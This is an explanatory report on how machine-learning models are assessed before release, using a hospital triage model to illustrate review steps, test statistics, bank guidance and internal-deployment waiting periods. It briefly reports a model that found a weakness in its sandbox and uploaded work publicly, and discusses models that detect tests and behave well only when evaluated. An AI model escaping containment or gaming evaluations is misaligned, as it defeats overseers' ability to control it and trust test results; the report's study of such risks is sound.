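# Assessing machine-learning models before release: internal review and customer oversight

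## What assessment before release involves, and who carries it out

Assessing a machine-learning model before release means finding out, before people come to depend on it, what it does well, where it fails and how much harm its failures could do. The organisation that built the model does part of this work, and an organisation that buys it can do another part, although it may not. Others sometimes take part too. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists outside researchers and independent auditors, alongside the developer's own staff, as sources of evaluation. Governments also have an interest, but they do not always make their terms public. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish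 it.

Assessment before release is meant to estimate risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Both depend on where people use the model and what they use it for, which causes much of the difficulty in estimating risk.

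### The parties, and the thing they assess

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its developer chooses a structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure changes them until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules the finished model follows, so people have to test it to learn what it does.

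To illustrate the roles, suppose a supplier trains a model on the records of past emergency patients. The model uses a new patient's age, vital signs and complaint to estimate how urgently that patient needs a doctor. A hospital buys the model, and its software group builds it into the electronic records so that a coloured score appears beside each name on the waiting list. Hospitals use the word "triage" for sorting patients by urgency. People who run release reviews borrowed it to describe sorting proposed releases by risk, so that the riskiest get the closest look.

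The supplier is the developer, which trains or adapts a model and supplies it to others. The hospital is the customer, which buys a model or builds a product on one, and uses it. The hospital's software group is a product team, the people who build and ship one product or feature. The supplier also has product teams, perhaps one for emergency medicine and another for X-rays. Each team's work must pass the supplier's release review, the internal process for deciding whether a model or feature may be released and on what conditions. For example, the supplier might be allowed to sell the urgency model for adult patients only.

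The model is also only part of what the nurses see. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that many of them blurred the boundary between the two terms. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under the recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. When judging risk, it helps to also count the prompts, tools, data, safeguards and users as part of the system, because the hazard a score poses depends partly on whether a nurse overrules or follows it, which can vary with the nurse's experience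 and tiredness.

The distinction between a model and an application built on it matters when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. A competent review of the model alone could have missed the effect of those components.

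### What each party can see

The supplier knows which hospitals its training records came from, which years they cover and who decided which patients had been "urgent". It has the results of its internal tests, including those of versions it abandoned. It knows about earlier failures. For example, the previous version may have underrated stroke patients whose main complaint was dizziness, and the engineers may think, but not be certain, that they have fixed this. They can also examine the model's internals, retrain it without some of the data and see what changes. Shevlane and colleagues argue that internal evaluation has no substitute because it combines this background knowledge with deep access to the model.

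The hospital has almost none of this. A buyer who reaches a model through a supplier's interface can send inputs and read outputs, and often little more. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a company that has to explain its predictions to the people they affect. The company cannot probe a bought model as it would one built in-house, so it has to base its explanations on those the supplier provides. Ordinary testing is also less reliable, because if the supplier's training data included some of the hospital's old records, a test on those records will make the model look better than it is, and the hospital cannot discover this by itself. The hospital also cannot easily rediscover the dizziness problem, since such patients may come in only a few times a year and it would need to know what to look for.

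A hospital assessing a supplier's model knows its own patients, staff and data, and the harm a mistake can do. The assessment needs this knowledge. Suppose the supplier's tests show that the model flags 90% of urgent patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and that one in five patients in those tests was urgent. Out of 1,000 patients, the model then flags 180 who are urgent and 80 who are not, so about 69% of its alarms are right. Now suppose that only one in twenty patients at this hospital is urgent. With the same error rates, 1,000 patients produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32% of the alarms are right. Although the model is unchanged and the supplier's figures were accurate, about two in three alarms are now false, and nurses may start to ignore them.

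The right threshold for raising an alarm also depends directly on how bad each kind of error is. Write *p* for the probability that a patient is urgent, *M* for the loss from missing an urgent patient and *F* for the loss from a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should act on any probability above about 2%. If it is only ten times as bad, because a nurse re-examines everyone in the waiting room every half hour, the threshold rises to about 9%. The supplier may know a great deal about medicine but not how often nurses at this hospital re-examine waiting patients.

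The supplier could perhaps find this out for one hospital, if confidentiality rules let it see the records, but doing so for hundreds of customers is implausible. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the developers of foundation models, which are general models that other companies adapt to many purposes, lack the capacity and the knowledge of each sector to do the adapting themselves. These developers are also unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification. The companies that modify the models may know too little about the underlying model to notice that they have weakened one of its safeguards.

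A customer does not know the model's history, and it may also misjudge its own situation. NIST warns that deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the original developer did not have in mind. The supplier and the customer may also measure risk differently. For example, the supplier may report average accuracy across all patients, while a hospital cares about the worst delay.

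Some faults are visible to neither the supplier nor the customer. For example, the hospital's software might fill in a missing blood pressure with a normal value, which did no harm in the old records system. In the supplier's training data, however, a missing blood pressure often meant that the patient was too ill for anyone to stop and measure it. The model would perform well in the supplier's tests, which used records with real gaps, and the hospital's software group would confirm that scores appeared beside the right names. Used together, the software and the model would underestimate how ill some of the sickest patients were. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a general feature of supply chains, in which a risk may arise from the interaction of parts supplied by different companies and may not appear until the whole system is in use. It also finds that suppliers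 tend to keep what they do know to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Companies that build systems on other companies' models therefore depend on their suppliers' assurances about how the models behave, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.

A hospital that trained its own model would know both the data and the patients. It would still have a conflict of interest, since people who have spent a year building something are not its best critics. NIST treats it as best practice to separate those who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer could set up an evaluation group that reports directly to the organisation's leaders and not to the team that built the model. In this arrangement, called independent validation, the checkers did not build the model and do not gain from its release. This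 addresses the conflict of interest but gives a checker at the supplier no knowledge of the hospital's patients.

### Three decisions, and an earlier one

In the hospital case, deploying a model involves three separate decisions, which different people make on different evidence.

The supplier decides whether to release the model, to which customers and with what restrictions. The hospital's software group decides whether to release the product, which is the records software with the score built in. That decision depends on things that did not exist when the supplier made its choice, such as how the software handles missing values and what a nurse sees when the model returns no answer. Then the head of the emergency department decides whether to use the product there, on which shifts, and whether a low score may ever move a patient down the list. If the hospital belongs to a group of four,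 the group may release the product once but face the decision about use four times, because what is sensible for a city hospital with a doctor always on the floor could be a poor choice for a rural clinic at night.

Each of these questions has to be answered separately. The supplier's approval means, at most, that the model has some acceptable uses. It does not show that the emergency department's use is one of them, because the supplier did not examine that use. Likewise, a model that the emergency department rejects may still work well elsewhere.

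Sources use "deployment" in different ways. Shevlane and colleagues use it for making a model available, whether inside a product or through an interface that other programmers can build on, which covers both the supplier's decision and the software group's. NIST speaks of deploying a model in a specific use case, which is closer to the emergency department's decision. European law is more exact. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the AI Act, defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or a general-purpose model available in the Union, and "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use. A "provider" develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name; a "deployer" uses it under its own authority. The hospital would probably be both,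 because it built a system for itself around a bought model.

None of the three decisions is final. If the supplier updates the model behind the interface, for example, the emergency department will have approved a version it no longer uses.

A developer can use a system inside its own company before any of this happens. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing real work. For example, the supplier's staff might use the new urgency model to label records for training its successor, and any error would then pass into the next version before hospitals had seen the current one.

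Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, reports that the company held a 24-hour review before it let staff use an early version widely. The review, Anthropic's first of this kind, was meant to give assurance that the model would not cause damage while working with the company's own infrastructure. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. The system card came out on 7 April, and even then only a small number of partners received the model, for defensive cybersecurity work. A review timed to the outside release would have come after more than a month of internal use.

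The version that employees use may also differ from the one that customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and with access to code and machines that no customer would have, so tests of the customer version do not cover the internal one. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively" in the usual definition of internal deployment. A model that customers can buy may also be helping to write its successor's training code, and a definition limited to unreleased models would leave it out.

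### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help show how well assessment before release works. Written designs show how a review is meant to work, and statistical reasoning can show what a test of a given size could detect if everyone followed the design, but neither shows that anyone did. Company records come closer to showing what happens in practice, but the company chooses what to put in them. Kwon and Casper make this complaint about internal use, where outsiders learn only what companies decide to disclose. Such records deserve more trust when they contain admissions that the company had no obvious reason to invent, and less when they contain only successes. Accounts of particular releases can show how people made a decision under pressure and who overruled whom, but not how often such things happen, because people have little reason to write about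 uneventful releases.

Studies of documentation can count what developers tell their customers, but they cannot show whether an unreported test was run or whether customers read the documents. Customers' own tests give the most direct evidence of whether a model works in a given place, but they are specific to that place, so their results generalize poorly to others. Customers with the staff to test a model and publish the result are also probably not typical.

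Interviews and surveys are the main way to learn why people inside companies do or skip this work, but they depend on what those people are willing to report. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia. Several of the studies found that practitioners who endorse a value in principle do not always prioritize it in daily work, so a survey showing wide support for careful review is weak evidence that it takes place. Controlled experiments, in which researchers give a tool to some teams and not to others, are the best way to learn whether the tool makes a difference, but Deng and colleagues counted just two, and results from a short exercise may not hold under a real deadline.

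## How a release review is designed, and what its tests can prove

A release review is a sequence of steps, each of which leaves a record and can stop the release. The nine steps in the table combine elements of several published frameworks, none of which uses this exact order. The example is again the supplier of the hospital urgency model.

| Step | Who acts | Record | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
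| Inventory | Product team enters the model; a central risk group keeps the list | Owner, version, training data, intended use | No entry, or no named owner |
| Triage | Risk group, using the product team's answers to a form | Risk tier and the reasons for it | Missing answers, or a use the supplier has ruled out |
| Listing of risks | Product team, with clinicians and security staff | Each hazard, its likelihood, severity and owner | A serious hazard with no planned test or safeguard |
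| Tests | Product team and red team | Test plan, pass marks, data and all results | A result below a pass mark |
| Safeguards | Product team | Each safeguard, new test results, residual risk | Residual risk above the supplier's limit |
| Independent validation | Independent validators | Validation report, including open objections | A serious objection without an answer |
| Decision | One named executive | Signed decision, conditions, accepted risks | The executive refuses or postpones |
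| Staged release | Product team and a few early customers | Results at each stage | An error rate above the limit for that stage |
| Monitoring | Supplier's operations staff, with reports from customers | Logs, incident reports, changes to the model | A serious incident or an untested update, after which the supplier restricts or withdraws the model |

### From the inventory to the list of risks

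Reviewers need an inventory because they can only review the models they know about. At a supplier with forty product teams, the X-ray group may have borrowed part of the urgency model without telling anyone. A mistake in the shared training records would then damage both products, and reviewers who looked at them one at a time would underestimate the total risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about banks, where several models may depend on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together.

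Reviewers have limited time, so they must decide which models need the most scrutiny. According to NIST's *Manage*, a page of the playbook that accompanies the agency's risk framework, organisations usually give more oversight to the risks they consider more serious. The Federal Reserve gives more specific criteria. A bank determines how "material" a model is from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material. By this reasoning, reviewers should examine a model that can move patients down a waiting list much more closely than one that predicts how many bandages to order.

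Sorting by use works less well for general-purpose models. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could be a risk even in a seemingly harmless setting. A language model that a hospital uses to draft discharge letters might also be good at finding security flaws in the hospital's software. Its developer would have to sort it by what it can do, but learns this mostly from tests that come after triage. A cautious developer could put every model more capable than its predecessors in the top tier until it has the test results.

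Auditors in most fields start their list of risks from a catalogue of past failures. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, observe that such a catalogue is hard to obtain for machine learning. They suggest going through the system's life cycle instead, from defining the task through managing the data and the model to deployment, and asking at each stage what could go wrong. For the urgency model, even defining the task is hard, because an "urgent" patient could be one whom a doctor judged urgent on arrival or one who turned out to be seriously ill. A model trained on doctors' judgements will repeat their mistakes.

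The team will not be able to measure every risk on its list. NIST's *Measure*, another page of the playbook, advises organisations to write down which risks they will not measure, and why. Without that record, someone who reads the file a year later cannot tell whether the model passed a test for a given risk or was never tested for it.

### Tests, safeguards and validation

The product team should fix its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that wanted 90% and got 88% can usually think of reasons why 88% is enough. NIST recommends defining acceptable limits, and also looking past averages to find groups of cases where the system often fails and mistakes could do serious harm. Stroke patients who complain mainly of dizziness would be such a group. In red teaming, testers also deliberately try to make the system fail, for example by entering a contradictory set of vital signs.

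Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test a model both alone and with the tools and filters that will surround it. They also want tests throughout development, since a safety-trained model may no longer show what the underlying model can do.

Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish compliance tests, which compare a system with its specification, from custom tests, which auditors devise when they think the developers have overlooked something. A compliance test would check whether the urgency model flags 90% of urgent patients. A custom test might delete the blood pressure readings to see how the scores change. Custom tests can find faults that the specification's writers never thought of, but they make audits harder to compare.

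After testing, the supplier decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, the four responses NIST lists. The supplier could mitigate the missing-reading problem with a warning on the nurse's screen, transfer some of the financial risk to an insurer, avoid the risk to children by selling the model for use on adults only, and accept the rest. It then has to repeat the tests, because the earlier ones were run without the warning. NIST suggests that developers establish procedures for disclosing the remaining risk, called residual risk, to the organisations that buy or use the system.

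Independent validators check all of this. The Federal Reserve describes their work as "effective challenge" and says they need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A company can easily supply the first two and forget the standing, but a validator who can only add a memo to the file will not stop a launch that the sales department has already announced.

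Benbouzid and colleagues endorse an earlier proposal that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, which auditors then try to refute. For example, the claim that a model finds 90% of urgent patients might depend on labels that nurses assigned in a hurry. To discover this, auditors need access to the records as well as the documents that summarise them.

### The decision, and what follows it

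According to NIST, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The organisation weighs the risks against the benefits and considers alternatives, including ones without AI. For example, more frequent checks of the waiting room might do as much good as the urgency model.

One named person should arguably make the release decision, since each member of a committee can assume that somebody else looked closely. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice, and even a good choice will struggle if the company has promised customers a date. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a particular model's release date. Some companies have also written down in advance what would make them stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison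 by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, lists commitments to halt deployment if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready as one of the components these policies share.

After a favourable decision, a developer can still release the model to customers in stages. Shevlane and colleagues describe developers widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. The supplier could begin at two hospitals, with the scores hidden from nurses, and compare the scores with what doctors later found. It could then show the scores on day shifts only. For each stage, it would need to set in advance a limit at which it would stop.

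Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the model, partly because nobody can foresee every use and developers keep changing their models. Shevlane and colleagues propose that a large update should go through the whole process again. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limited use inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed. In one case, a model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the closed environment meant to block outside access, found one, and uploaded its work to a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

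### Where the frameworks differ

The published frameworks disagree about when a review should start and what standard it should apply. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) has internal auditors take a project through five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage has its own documents, and the auditors judge the system against principles the company has adopted. The paper demonstrates the method on a fictional consulting firm with two hypothetical clients, which makes the procedure clear but cannot show how many faults it would catch. Benbouzid and colleagues doubt that an audit against a company's own principles can establish whether a system is ethical. They also want a procedure that outsiders can use at any point in a system's life.

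*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) starts the review process much earlier, when the model is only an idea. It adapts a scale that NASA uses for spacecraft technology. A project starts at level 0 and has to pass a review to leave each level, and the reviewers change as it matures. The head of the laboratory alone reviews level 0, fellow researchers review level 1, and engineers join at level 3. Product managers usually first see the work at level 4. Level 5, where research hands the technology over to a product group, should be hard to leave because the organisation is then committing serious money. Throughout, each project has a short document called a TRL Card, which records its methods, its progress and any ethical concerns.

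In this scheme, a system's level is that of its least mature part, a rule that would be useful in almost any release review. A hospital product that combines a thoroughly tested model with a newly written interface is only as ready as the interface. Lavin and colleagues also expect projects to move backwards at times, so a model that fails a review can return to research instead of being cancelled. They call the approach proven and illustrate it with real projects in areas such as medical diagnostics and satellite imagery, but these examples cannot show that the projects would have gone worse without it.

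Shevlane and colleagues address extreme harm from general-purpose models, such as help with weapons or attacks on computer systems. Before the main training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run, which goes further than any release gate. But the paper deliberately leaves out harm from a model doing an important job badly, so the urgency model could pass every test in it and still miss strokes.

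The NIST framework covers both kinds of harm but does not prescribe an order of steps or a level of acceptable risk. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so two suppliers could follow the framework faithfully, have the same test results, and make opposite decisions.

### The bank guidance of April 2026

Banks have reviewed models for longer than most technology companies have, because a bad credit model can lose them a lot of money. On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators issued new joint guidance (SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 document that much of this practice was based on. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. NIST's playbook still lists SR 11-7 and the handbook among its references.

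Under SR 26-2, validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. It has three components. Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and choice of data. They compare its outputs with what happened, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. The bank then keeps monitoring the model as products, clients and markets change. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model sooner, sound practice is to tell the people concerned about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The regulators consider the rigour of the review more important than the validators' position in the organisation, whereas NIST puts more weight on separate testing teams.

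The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its model's code, data or methods, but still expects validation, by the bank or an outside party, to be an important part of managing the risk. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and documenting and evaluating any changes made to suit the bank. Outcomes analysis is especially useful for vendor models because it does not require the vendor's code. A bank can run a vendor's credit model on loans it made five years ago and count how many of the predicted defaults occurred. A hospital could do something similar with past patients, so long as their records were not in the vendor's training data.

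The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, although regulators may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it is unclear whether the hardship of a wrongly refused borrower counts.

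The guidance's largest omission is in a footnote, which excludes generative AI (which produces text or images) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence) because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. Other machine-learning models are still covered, so the guidance applies to a bank's model for predicting defaults but not to the chatbot that explains a refusal to the customer. The bank is supposed to use its general risk practices to choose controls for the chatbot. Generative and agentic models are probably the hardest to validate, but for now they have the least specific guidance. The OCC said in April that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including these two kinds.

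### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of uses, and testers pick *n* uses at random and see no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can find the value of *p* that would make it only 5% likely, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

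After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The actual number could be lower, or even zero, but the tests do not rule out 10,000. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million clean tests.

The bound is also much looser for any particular group of users. If the 3,000 tests are split evenly over 30 groups, each group has only 100, and the bound for each is 3%. The model could pass every test and still fail one user in 33 in some group. To get the bound down to 0.1% for every group, the supplier would need 3,000 tests for each, or 90,000 in all.

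The 95% means that a model whose true rate equals the bound would produce a clean run only one time in twenty. A developer that submitted twenty such models to the same test would, on average, release one of them. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

Rare faults are easy to miss. If a fault affects one use in 10,000, 3,000 random tests have only about a 26% chance of hitting it, yet it would occur about 1,000 times in 10 million uses. One failure in *n* tests raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests, so a gate that allows one failure is noticeably weaker than one that allows none.

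The same arithmetic applies to other parts of the review. If the risk group picks 60 low-tier models at random, reviews them fully and finds that none belonged in a higher tier, it can conclude with the same confidence that at most about 5% of the low-tier models are misfiled. Staged release in effect adds more tests, under real conditions. If the model is used on the first 30,000 patients at early hospitals without a failure, the bound falls to 0.01%, but any failure at this stage would involve a real patient.

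### Why the bounds are weaker in practice

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of future uses, which they rarely are. Suppose only 30 of the supplier's 3,000 test patients were over 85, but a hospital near several nursing homes gets a fifth of its patients from this group. Even if the model passed all 30 of those tests, its failure rate for patients over 85 could be as high as about 10%. Failures in this group alone could affect 2% of the hospital's patients, twenty times the supplier's overall bound.

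Tests can also duplicate each other. If someone produces 3,000 test cases by writing 100 and rewording each of them 30 times, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, there are effectively only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. The bound also depends on how many failures the grader, whether a person or a program, notices. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

Tests on a random sample of inputs are a poor measure of how a model will withstand attackers, who do not choose their inputs at random. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, an attacker has about a 63% chance of causing at least one in 1,000 attempts, which a program can make in minutes. Reviews therefore need red teaming as well as random tests. However, red teaming gives no comparable bound on the failure rate, because nobody knows what fraction of possible attacks the red team has tried.

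Adjusting a model until it passes the release tests can also make the results misleading. If a model fails 1% of the time, a first round of 3,000 tests finds about 30 failures. The team fixes those 30 cases, and a second round on the same tests finds none. The formula now gives an upper bound of 0.1%, but the true failure rate may still be close to 1%, because the team fixed only the individual cases and not their cause. Using new tests each round would help, but a model can still pass by chance if the team tries enough times. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and none of the team's changes makes any difference, the model has a 5% chance of passing each new round of 3,000 tests, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A validator therefore needs to know how many attempts there were.

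Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberately training a model to pass an audit with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a test. They note that a model can also be trained on the test by accident, if the questions are published online and end up in the training data, and they recommend keeping some tests private. Private tests don't completely solve the problem, since a developer that discards every model that fails will, over the years, select for methods that produce models that pass, whatever the reason they pass.

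The arithmetic is least reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues warn that such a model could deliberately behave well during evaluation. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 tests show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the bound on its failure rate in such situations is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. Testers can make the tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend not relying on behaviour alone.

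Tests for dangerous capabilities have a related weakness even if the model is not hiding anything, because testers may not know how to bring out what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. If a model fails a dangerous task a thousand times with the same poor prompt, testers learn little about what it could do with a better one.

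### Combining two checks

Reviews use several checks because every check misses something. Suppose the product team's tests miss 10% of faults and independent validation also misses 10%. If the misses are statistically independent, the two checks together miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If both miss exactly the same faults, they together miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, the combined miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed faults that the second check also misses. If that share is half, the combined rate is 5%.

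Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. A validator who reports to a different executive is still not statistically independent of the product team if both use the same test data, the same definition of "urgent" and the same automatic grader. Two checks with different methods, such as a test on past records and a nurse trying out the software, will probably miss fewer of the same problems. They could even do better than 1% if each tends to catch what the other misses.

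A developer can measure how often two checks miss the same faults by planting known faults and counting how many get past both. It can also estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by comparing what two reviewers find. Say that one finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If this reviewer finds 60% of all faults, then 30 is 60% of the total, so the total is 50. The two lists contain 46 different faults, which leaves about four undiscovered. But if some faults are easy to find and both reviewers find those, the estimate is too low, possibly by a lot.

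### A minimum testing period before internal use

More computers can speed up only part of a review. A developer could run 3,000 short tests in an hour, so a compulsory wait adds nothing for those tests. But people need time to read the results, think of new attacks, fix a fault and test the repaired version, and they have to do these steps one after another. If each cycle takes a week, a 14-day wait has room for two cycles and a 60-day wait for about eight.

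Thin evidence suggests that the time allowed for testing matters. In a second-hand report, TechBriefly (2025) relayed the accounts of eight unnamed OpenAI employees and outside testers, who said they had been given only days to evaluate new models. According to these sources, GPT-4's testers had six months and found some concerning capabilities only after two. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had access to models: three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, and three working days for the UK government's testers of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The evaluation company Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. An AI model compiled the list, its author checked only parts of it, and the figures exclude testing by the developers themselves. The EU's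 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers.

The argument for testing models before *internal* use is that they can cause harm before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that insiders could misuse a model, that it could act against its developers' intentions, and that it could be stolen. It calls for earlier tests and better forecasts before training. Anthropic took a step in this direction with its 24-hour review before wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but a day is too short for even one of the weekly cycles described above.

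annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a detailed design. The developer sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing. The rule applies to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly says its model is exempt pays a penalty. In an emergency the auditor can release one named version for one purpose, for example to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage. Training may continue during the wait. annawang fears that a rule against it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

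Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule than annawang's, which would cover every internal use apart from safety testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, proposes "speed limits" as one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The report attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in a race that investors are watching, and Amodei has said that the 14-day period may grow.

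Delaying a release can cause harm, which for an ordinary product can at least be expressed in numbers. Suppose that the urgency model would prevent two dangerous delays in treatment a day across all the supplier's hospitals. Thirty more days of testing would then leave 60 such delays unprevented. If there is a 10% chance that the extra testing finds a fault that would otherwise have harmed 1,000 patients, it prevents 100 cases of harm on average and is worth doing. If the chance is 5%, it prevents only 50 and is not worth doing. The supplier doesn't know in advance how many delays the model would prevent or how much harm the testing would prevent, but the calculation shows what it has to weigh, and why a fixed testing period will be too long for some models and too short for others.

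In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period for the most advanced models would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimated that making each new model wait 60 days before it helps with research would delay ASI by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock present this as a criticism, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The same estimates could somewhat reassure a developer worried about falling behind, to the extent that the forecasting model can be trusted.

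Delaying only a model's public release may itself cause harm. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a tentative essay written while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the public, argues that such delays widen the gap between what a company's staff can use and what everyone else can see. Outside researchers get less chance to study the strongest models, and society has less time to adjust. The essay grants that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too. For models that could almost or fully automate AI research, it proposes reversing the usual order, so that companies release them to the public before using them for that research themselves.

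## What companies report about their own reviews

Several large developers publish accounts of the reviews they run. One of the most detailed is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's third, which covers reviews from July 2025 to June 2026. Meta and Google have published less, although journalists have seen some of Meta's internal documents.

### Sorting thousands of releases

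Microsoft rewrote its internal rules for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, during the year. The standard follows the four headings of the NIST framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and adds a central review before release. An employee who wants to release something answers a few factual questions, and the answers automatically determine which requirements the project must meet.

Factual questions are harder to answer wrongly than questions of judgement. A team that wants to ship its product will be tempted to answer "no" to "Is this risky?", but it can hardly be mistaken about whether the product can send emails. However, a fixed set of questions can miss risks that its writers did not foresee. Microsoft partly addresses this with an Emerging Technologies programme, started in 2025, which gives teams early guidance on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as long-term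 memory. The company has also added quality checks on how projects are sorted, but it does not report how often it finds one in the wrong group.

Some projects also get a closer review, called a Sensitive Use review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are systems that prioritise access to healthcare, safety alerts in industrial workplaces, and cameras with image recognition in public places, which could restrict the right of assembly. The hospital urgency model would qualify because it affects who sees a doctor first. The criteria include misuse, so a team cannot avoid review by saying it intends the product only for harmless purposes.

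From July 2025 to June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, or about ten per working day. The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases that year, nearly a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21% (about 28 cases) were for healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (about 13 cases) were for financial services.

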